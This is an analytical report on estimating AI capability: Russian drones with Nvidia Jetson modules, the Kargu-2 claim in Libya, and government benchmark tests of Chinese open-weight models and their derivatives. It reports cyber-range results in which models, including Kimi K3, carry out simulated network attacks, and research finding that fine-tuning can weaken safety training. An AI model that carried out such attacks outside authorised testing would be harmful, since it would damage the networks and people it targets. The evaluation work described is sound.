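The processor limits the software that a drone can run. The Orin NX, the version that Ukrainian sources reported in the Shahed, can perform up to 157 trillion simple operations a second, according to Volný's *Ukrajinská rozvědka* (2026). If the software achieves a tenth of that speed and has to examine ten images a second, it can spend about 1.6 trillion operations on each image. If a modest object-recognition model needs 100 billion operations per image, the chip is about sixteen times as fast as it needs to be.

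The module's memory limits how many weights the model can have. If the module has 8 gigabytes of memory and each weight takes one byte, the model can have at most 8 billion weights, and in practice fewer, because the images and the operating system also take up memory. DeepSeek's V4 Pro would need 200 times as much memory, so an analyst can be confident that no model of that size was running on the drone.

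But this limit is loose. The fastest Orin modules are nearly twice as fast as the NX, and reports often name only the Orin family. Engineers can also store a weight in less than a byte. The limit doesn't apply if the drone can send pictures to a larger computer elsewhere, which the V2U's modem might have allowed. A model's size also doesn't show how good it is, since a small model may recognise tanks better than a large one if it was trained on more suitable pictures.

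Examiners must next work out what the software was for. A list of the objects a model can recognise shows what its developers wanted it to find, but the same model could mark vehicles on a pilot's screen, correct the drone's aim in the last seconds or decide when to attack. Volný cites a report of Jetson chips in the Zala Z20, a Russian reconnaissance drone. Earlier strike drones with AI generally needed a pilot to confirm the target, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*. Examiners can tell these uses apart if they recover the code that controls the flight and the warhead. Even then, they need to know whether the autonomous mode was switched on, because developers often leave unfinished or disabled functions in a program.

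Inferring reliability from function is the weakest step. In Zaporizhzhia the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. It never reached the target it had apparently selected, but an observer who counted only the three deaths would have called the attack a success. The recognition software may have worked while the flight control failed, or it may have picked a target that the drone could not reach.

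The small sample makes the hit rate even harder to estimate. Even if investigators confirmed that two of the six drones hit their targets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), but he gives no rate. Defenders are also trying to cause more errors. Tom's Hardware reports that they have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, so a rate measured in July might not hold in October.

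An analyst who is 80% sure of each of the three steps, assuming the earlier steps hold, should be only about 51% sure of the conclusion, because the probabilities multiply.

### What a cheap computer shows about Russia

Jetson Orin modules start at $249, and American export controls on AI chips for data centres do not cover them. Nvidia says it doesn't sell them in Russia, but that many resellers offer used ones. The circuit board that held the module in the Zaporizhzhia drones was stamped "Made in China". As with Huawei's processors, the drones' performance depends on work done in several countries.

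Much of the software may be borrowed too. A competent student could download a publicly available vision model and fine-tune it on a few thousand pictures of fuel tanks or trucks. Neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware says where the model in the Molniya came from. If it was a modified public model, Russian developers may have contributed mainly the pictures, the link to the autopilot and the testing.

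A Stanford University study ranked Russia 28th of 36 countries by the overall strength of their AI industries, according to UNN's *Putin-technophobe hinders AI development in Russia, country loses IT specialists*. If Russia can build an autonomous drone, most of the countries ranked above it probably could too, so such a drone is weak evidence of how advanced its maker is in AI.

Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, accepts that Russia lags in frontier models but argues that its investment in narrow uses is making it a leader in applying machine learning to war. The wreckage is better evidence of that investment than of leadership, since Ukraine has tested its own fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea, and Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

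Recovered drones are more useful evidence of what Russia can field. A country can put weapons into production quickly even with foreign chips and a mediocre model. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson to four families of Russian weapons. Hindustan Times' *Russia Is Churning Out Smart, Cheap New Weapons* reports that Russia's newest Geran drones and cruise missiles went from development to mass production within a couple of years, and quotes Bondar as saying that the West tends to underestimate how quickly Russia moves from experiment to production.

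The parts also show how long that might last. In *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile*, Dovhaniuk dates the module in the S-71 to March 2025. It therefore went from an American company's production line to a recovered Russian missile in about 17 months, well after Nvidia had left the Russian market. CSIS describes how investigators who knew the number of navigation modules in a smuggling network could estimate when Russia would run out. They could do the same for AI computers if the manufacturer knew which units had been diverted, though diverted units are harder to count when a product has so many resellers.

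### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim about an autonomous attack came from Libya, where Turkey backed the Tripoli government against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been set to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

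News coverage soon reported this as the first killing by a robot, which the Panel had not claimed. The "or" in its account leaves open which kind of drone struck the convoys, and its main text gives no source for the sentence about programming. The Panel was monitoring an arms embargo, so it had to show that Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya but did not need to establish how the drone was flown.

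Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) noted that it was unclear whether the attack had killed any soldiers, although the experts implied that it probably had. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also found no definite statement that the drones had killed people without human supervision. A news article reproduced in a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross quotes the Panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but in the Panel's own paragraph those words follow a sentence about Pantsir air-defence systems and seem to refer to those systems.

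STM denied that its Kargu-2 drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The company knew its product best, but it also had an obvious reason to avoid being known for the first killing by a robot. KPBS (2021) was careful not to overstate the drone's capability, writing that it "purports to use" machine learning against its targets.

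Neither witnesses nor ordinary wreckage could show whether the Kargu-2 was flying itself in Libya, because a pilot can also fly it by hand. The dive looks the same from the ground either way. The drone needs a radio for manual flight, so finding one in the debris would not show whether anyone was using it. The Molniya's missing antenna, by contrast, ruled out a radio link. In Libya, investigators would have needed the drone's log or a recording of radio traffic at the moment of the attack.

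### What intact memory would add

A log may record what the camera saw, how the software classified it, and whether the drone received an outside command. An examiner could then say what the drone did on one flight rather than what it was able to do. The stored terrain images show which areas the planners had in mind and perhaps how recent their pictures were. Files from several drones recovered months apart would show how often the developers update the software and whether it is improving.

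The model's weights would be the most valuable find. A laboratory that had the weights and the code to run them could test the model on thousands of pictures of trucks, fuel tanks and decoys and measure its error rate. These tests would not reproduce the vibration, smoke and bad light of a real attack, but they would provide far more trials than six drones can. The laboratory could also compare the weights with those of public models to see whether the developers had started from one.

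Examiners who copy an encrypted storage chip get meaningless data unless they also have the key, which may be inside a processor designed not to reveal it. Software can also erase its files when an attack fails. Data held only in working memory is usually lost soon after the power goes off. An explosion often destroys the remaining data, so surviving logs, like the PL-15 debris in India, come disproportionately from weapons that failed.

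The drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia may have had unprotected memory because they were test models that their developers had not yet protected. Those developers have now read in the press what Ukrainian investigators found, and they could easily encrypt the next version.

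## Government tests of downloaded Chinese models

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes the weights, so a laboratory can run the same file thousands of times on tasks of its choosing. The tester is the only user whose skill affects the score. To test a Russian drone's AI this way, Ukrainian investigators first need to recover the weights from the wreckage.

### Running the maker's own file

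CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI downloads the weights of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face and runs them on cloud servers it controls. CAISI doesn't query the companies' own services, and it warns that tests of those services might give different results.

A tester still has to decide which version of the file to run. Rounding the weights saves memory but may make a model worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per weight instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to give its customers the 8-bit version. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the rounding had not made the model much worse.

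For V4 Pro, CAISI used Nvidia H200 and B200 processors and DeepSeek's recommended settings. These include how much text the model can take in and write, how random its word choices are, its standing instructions and whether it keeps its earlier reasoning. CAISI also set the model to reason for as long as it could. CAISI reproduced the published score for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

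This check could miss a fault in the software that runs programs and returns their results, because GPQA-Diamond only requires the model to answer questions. Two of V4 Pro's other results suggest that such a fault doesn't explain its lag. V4 Pro had to use that software on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, and came within five percentage points of Opus 4.6. It also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles for which CAISI lists no agent budget.

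### The evaluations of 2025

NIST (2025) announced the change to CAISI in June 2025, and the government's AI Action Plan then directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The first appeared on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

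Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's next evaluation, which repeated the earlier results for comparison, supports his claim only on some subjects. V3.1 scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of security exercises, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%.

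That next evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description fits the two models' tie on Cybench better than their results on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, where Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. Kimi also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics. CAISI published the score for each benchmark, so readers could check its descriptions and the minister's.

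### Nine benchmarks for V4 Pro

The evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, used nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI reported these scores:

| Benchmark | Tasks | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Security puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Bugs in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
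| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
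| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and beat Opus 4.6 on four of those. On the other three, it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. The 32% score on security puzzles is less certain than the other scores because CAISI ran only some of the 285 puzzles and estimated the results for the rest.

Two of the three large gaps are on held-out tests, which the tester keeps off the public internet so the questions can't end up in a model's training data. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it. CAISI also used ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps "semi-private", which means a few outsiders may have seen them.

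This pattern might mean that DeepSeek had trained on the public questions, but the scores alone can't distinguish that from legitimate practice on similar tasks. V4 Pro also had its largest deficit on the security puzzles, even though CAISI lists them as a public benchmark. DeepSeek had not reported a score for them, so it may have paid them less attention.

The public tests may also be too easy to separate these models. The three mathematics sets have 30, 58 and 55 problems, so one problem is the difference between 97% and 100% on the smallest. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, scored within three points of V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified, FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond. V4 Pro's scores on those three tests are therefore weak evidence that it was nearly as capable as GPT-5.5, since a clearly less capable model scored about the same.

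For the programming and security tasks, CAISI gave every model the same scaffolding, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. CAISI also limited each attempt to 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-Bench Verified and one million on PortBench and the security puzzles. It weights tokens because the scaffolding sends the record of the task back to the model at every step, so the model reads the same text many times. The weighted total is the number of tokens the model writes, plus 23% of the distinct tokens it reads, plus 2% of all the tokens it reads, including repeats. A model that wrote 300,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which one million were distinct, would have used 930,000 weighted tokens.

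### From scores to months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. The AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. The formula is:

*chance that model i solves task j = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)*

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues used. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. It gave the five domains equal weight, so three mathematics sets together counted no more than one set of abstract puzzles.

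The fit gave V4 Pro an ability of 800 points, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. On this scale, 200 more points triple the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over V4 Pro therefore multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. The 3 is rounded, and CAISI later said that 400 points mean ten times the odds, which would make the factor about 14.

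A factor of 12.5 affects easy and hard tasks very differently. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about 58%. If V4 Pro has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about 99%, a difference few benchmarks are large enough to detect.

The factor applies to single tasks, so readers won't find it by comparing the percentages in the table. If a benchmark contained equal numbers of those hard and easy tasks, V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 79%, close to their actual scores on PortBench. The odds calculated from these averages differ by a factor of less than four, even though GPT-5.5 has 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds of success on every task.

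CAISI estimated the lag from the ability scores by matching V4 Pro with GPT-5. If GPT-5 was also near 800 points, the American frontier rose from there to 1260 in about eight months, or roughly 57 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, equals only about half a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks affects the estimate far more, since the lag was two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected.

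CAISI's 2025 scores for GPT-5 show how much that choice matters. V4 Pro beat GPT-5 on all four benchmarks that appear in both years' tables, by 11 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by three to five on the others. If CAISI's settings were comparable in the two years, GPT-5 must have matched V4 Pro overall by doing better on other tests, presumably including the held-out ones. The eight-month figure therefore depends mostly on whether one judges those tests to be the better guide. They probably are for estimating what a model can do on new problems, but there are only a few of them.

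The formula also gives each model a single ability score. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts well. A single score works well when models share the same strengths and weaknesses. V4 Pro roughly matches the best American models at competition mathematics but is far behind them on security puzzles, so a single lag of eight months overstates the gap in mathematics and may understate it in security.

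### GLM-5.2 and the changing set of tests

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 two months later implied a lag of about six months. Part of this apparent improvement may come from a change in the tests. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark for which it reported no V4 Pro result. GLM-5.2 showed no progress over V4 Pro on PortBench, the held-out test used in both evaluations, scoring 42% to V4 Pro's 44%.

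Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6, which had scored 60%. As with V4 Pro, the Chinese company's claim held up better on familiar public tests than on a private one. However, two models and one private programming test are limited evidence for a general rule.

### The British cyber study

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber skill but measures it in more depth. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which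 was five months older.

UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and the institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an American model that is seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new.

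V4 Pro's lag was therefore about five months on short tasks and more than seven on a long one. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also points out that a model may stall because it doesn't know how to do the next step or because it can't keep to a plan for that long. The difference matters to an analyst because better scaffolding might help a model keep to a plan but probably wouldn't supply missing knowledge.

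The British result supports CAISI's on GLM-5.2's cyber ability. Both institutes chose Opus 4.6 as the closest match, although they used different tasks. The results are not completely independent, because CAISI runs its tests in Inspect, software that UK AISI provides, and a fault in Inspect could affect both.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of its cyber ability on 23 July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they explain that the model's hosting setup limited them to a selection of tests. They may therefore have had less control over how the model ran than CAISI had with V4 Pro. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

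ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks are all based on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives GLM-5.2's score as 24.4%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, while the leading American models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

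Scores on ExploitBench may depend noticeably on the set-up. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, with a stated error of 0.9 points. The three-point difference between the two GLM-5.2 scores is more than a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, but small compared with the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American average.

That average can't be converted into a lag because the American models are unnamed, as Shen notes, so there is no release date to count from. In the report on GLM-5.2, the best American score on ExploitBench was 57%, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A jump to 76% in two weeks probably means that the institutes had included newer American models. If so, Kimi K3 may have been further behind the leading models than GLM-5.2 was in early July, even though it scored higher.

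UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine averaged only about step 15. The two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

One completion is enough to set a lower bound, because it shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes carry out a long attack from start to finish. The average of 17 steps would not have revealed this. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The range is also easier than a real company's network because it has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms and contains an attack route that its designers built in. The institutes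 conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the makers' outer safeguards on the American models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. This gave the American models an advantage of a kind. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so the comparison seems fair as a measure of what the models can do, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from the American ones. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of a filtered American model, which would help explain Kimi K3's weakness in this field.

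### Token limits and light elicitation

A fixed token limit might hurt V4 Pro more than most models, because a model set to think for as long as possible reaches the limit sooner. CAISI says it controlled budgets and scaffolding across all benchmarks to make the models comparable. But equal limits are fair only if models benefit equally from more tokens, and CAISI's report doesn't show whether they do, because it gives results at only one limit for each benchmark.

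UK AISI addresses the token limit better. It repeated its comparison on all 96 of its short tasks, with 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same American models as before. The limit may have lowered all the models' scores, but it doesn't seem to have changed the lag. The institute also plots progress on its cyber ranges against tokens used. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

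Testers could also give each model the same amount of money rather than the same number of tokens. UK AISI estimated that a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the makers' advertised prices, so $85 would buy about 70 runs of V4 Pro. The extra runs would help a great deal with a step that V4 Pro manages occasionally, but not with one it can never do. Tests with equal token limits don't measure this advantage of cheap models, which matters more for judging what a state could field than for judging how good its engineers are.

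Whether a test has elicited a model's full capabilities is harder to settle. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts and access to tools. They estimated that most of these methods raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

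In CAISI's more recent test of GLM-5.2, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a short instruction that Z.ai recommends. The instruction tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its degree of confidence. It probably didn't make the model better at mathematics, and may only have made the answers easier to mark. But the effect was larger than V4 Pro's deficit to GPT-5.5 on any of the three mathematics sets, so rankings that close to the ceiling can depend on whether the prompt includes such an instruction.

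The gain can be much larger on agentic tasks. Project Naptime's scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, multiplying its odds of success by about 46. On CAISI's scale, that would be roughly 700 points, more than the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. This gain was unusually large and on a narrow type of task, and newer models may gain less because their developers already train them to use tools. It still shows that elicitation can matter even when the gap is 460 points.

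A lag estimate is skewed only if the testers elicit one side's models better than the other's. UK AISI says that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" the open models' maximum capability because it made no special effort to improve their performance. "Slightly" is a judgement, since the institute reports no experiment that measured the loss. CAISI gives all models the same simple scaffolding, which may suit some better than others. American companies also cooperate with the testers, at least by supplying versions without outer safeguards, while CAISI relied on published recommendations for DeepSeek's model. Any error probably makes the Chinese models look a little worse than they are. Neither institute trained the models further before testing them, although anyone who downloads the weights could do so.

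### The tester's national interest

The Decoder's suspicion that CAISI has a political agenda has some basis in how the government has used and managed the centre. Lutnick presented its first evaluation as proof of American dominance. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The same report said that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be before most of its 2026 evaluations appeared. According to The Decoder, Kratsios has also publicly accused Moonshot, a company whose model the centre tested, of copying an American model.

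CAISI doesn't address the charge directly in its reports, but some of its methods partly counter it. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have dropped the tests on which V4 Pro did well. It also followed DeepSeek's recommended settings and published results favorable to V4 Pro, including its strength in mathematics and its lower cost than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

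These precautions leave some room for bias. Even if CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, it could have picked ones it expected to favour American models. Its conclusions also depend heavily on PortBench, which outsiders can't inspect, though in May CAISI promised a detailed description. A private test has to stay private to be useful, so the best remedy is for someone else to build another. For this reason, UK AISI's agreement about GLM-5.2 is reassuring, although Britain is an American ally and its study covered only cyber skill. A similar finding from a country without a stake in the contest would be more persuasive.

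A government can also influence the public record by deciding which results to release. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Tom's Hardware ranks as the leading Chinese model. If the centre has tested that model, readers outside the government don't know whether the centre found that the gap had grown or shrunk.

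## Modified copies and hosted versions of a model

CAISI could download and run the maker's own model file, but many of the systems analysts see in use are copies that someone has changed, or services whose operators don't show customers what they are running. Some changes barely affect a model's score, while others account for much of it, so analysts have to find out what the third party did before they credit the result to the maker.

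### What common changes do to a score

Compression usually changes a model least. The most common method is quantization, which rounds the model's weights. CAISI allowed for this rounding when it tested GLM-5.2. A model with 1.04 trillion weights takes up about 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about half a terabyte at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the file also contains scale factors that convert these values back into approximate weights.

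Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2025) ran more than half a million evaluations of compressed Llama 3.1 models in *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?*. One 8-bit format lost essentially no accuracy, and another lost 1–3% when well tuned. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* that reasoning models could also keep their accuracy at 8 bits, or with 4-bit weights if the rest of the calculation stayed at 16 bits. Lower precision risked significant losses, which depended partly on task difficulty. An analyst who tests a compressed copy only on easy questions may therefore miss the loss in accuracy.

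The number of bits doesn't fully describe the compression. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the programming-tools company trained a model with a 4-bit format. Training collapsed with the format's standard scale factors but worked when Cursor gave each token its own scale factor. A faster but slightly less exact method of division also ruined training after about a hundred steps. Training is probably more sensitive to such errors than ordinary use is, but two "4-bit" copies of a model may still behave differently.

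Merging combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. It needs no further training, but it normally works only if the models share an ancestor. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke et al., 2025) describes how TNG, a German consultancy, merged two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and R1. The merged model was about as capable as R1 but wrote about 40% fewer tokens, which made it cheaper to run. All of its weights came from DeepSeek, so it remained good evidence of what DeepSeek could build.

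Added tools and scaffolding can raise or lower a model's score. With its weights unchanged, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 6.4 points lower in Cursor's scaffolding than Z.ai had reported on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software bugs in several programming languages. It scored 3.4 points higher than reported on Terminal-Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so a third party may make a derivative dangerous without meaning to. They also point out that a flaw in a base model can spread to everything built on it. If several unrelated companies' derivatives share a flaw, the base model is the most likely source.

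### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Cursor's Composer 2 shows how much a model can gain from further training. Cursor released it in March 2026 for work on software projects. It is derived from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model Moonshot had published two months earlier.

Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further to predict text, mostly computer code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and training adjusts its weights to make the more successful attempts more likely. The tasks resembled customers' requests, and the model had the same tools as in Cursor's product.

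Cursor tested both models in its own scaffolding and also listed the scores that Moonshot had published for Kimi K2.5:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's score | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's scaffolding | Composer 2, Cursor's scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | – | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's training added 8.6 points if Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 both use Cursor's scaffolding, but only 0.7 points if Composer 2 is compared with the score Moonshot achieved with Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* seems to use the second comparison, since it calls the two models' performance on this benchmark similar.

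Both comparisons have a weakness. Cursor trained Composer 2 in its own scaffolding, so a test in that scaffolding favours the derivative. Moonshot presumably chose a set-up that suited Kimi K2.5, and may have used different instructions or more computing power. Cursor's scaffolding also lowered the two Chinese models' scores on this benchmark by six to eight points, but lowered the scores of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by only about two. Kimi K2.5 may therefore have lost points because it had not been trained with Cursor's tools.

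The gain on CursorBench is much larger, at 25 points. Cursor built this private benchmark from its own engineers' work. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines on the two SWE-bench sets that Cursor examined, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor plausibly argues that these tasks are closer to real programming, but they also test how well a model fits Cursor's own way of working.

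Other measurements support the view that Cursor made a strong programming model. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Composer 2.5, released in May, scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked the model third on its index of coding agents. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 file as Composer 2, so its improvement came from Cursor's work and isn't evidence of progress at Moonshot.

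Cursor has also described its contribution as a share of the total computation. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2. If so, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%, which would mean nearly six times as much.

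These shares of training don't measure how much each company contributed to the model's ability. Cursor reports that the model's errors in predicting the company's private code fell linearly with the logarithm of training, so each further improvement of the same size took several times as much training as the one before. Moonshot's quarter came first and probably supplied most of the general knowledge, while Cursor's three-quarters went mainly into one field.

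Cursor's training might also have uncovered ability that Kimi K2.5 already had. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to find that solution on the first attempt without extending the range of tasks it can solve. If that is all the training did, the derivative's score is fair evidence of what Moonshot's model could already do.

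To check for this, Cursor tracked both the model's average score and its best result from several attempts, and both rose during reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions. The evidence supports that interpretation, but a model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts will usually seem unable to solve it if the tester allows only a few. The measurements also began after Cursor's first round of training, so they don't show how much that round had already changed Moonshot's original model.

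As with Project Naptime's scaffolding for GPT-4 Turbo, Composer 2's score is a lower bound on the original developer's capability only if that developer, here Moonshot, could have done the extra work itself. Cursor could build tasks around what its many customers ask for, and it used Nvidia B300 processors, which are newer than the H200s that the US government had cleared for some Chinese buyers. Moonshot may have had neither comparable customer requests nor B300s.

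Cursor's choice of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as a base model is weak evidence that Moonshot is the most advanced Chinese AI company. Cursor compared three Chinese models on their knowledge of programming, their memory for a long series of edits and their ability to predict Cursor's private code. Kimi K2.5 did best on programming knowledge, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2, but DeepSeek's model did best on the other two measures. Cursor chose Kimi partly because it ran efficiently on Cursor's computers.

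Cursor also ignored the candidates' scores on agentic programming, because it had found that reinforcement learning can change them drastically. For the same reason, an analyst can tell little from Composer 2's skill at long programming tasks about how well the original Kimi K2.5 does them.

Cursor's next model could show how much the company depended on its Chinese base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the company has also told two congressional committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. But if the new model is better than Composer 2.5, the extra computation may be the reason. A fairer test would apply the same training to Kimi K2.5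 and to an American base model of similar size.

### ChatBIT and Llama

Composer 2 outperformed its base model on the tasks Cursor cared about. A derivative can also make the original maker look much weaker than it is. In November 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* described ChatBIT, a model for military intelligence work. Some of its developers belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body.

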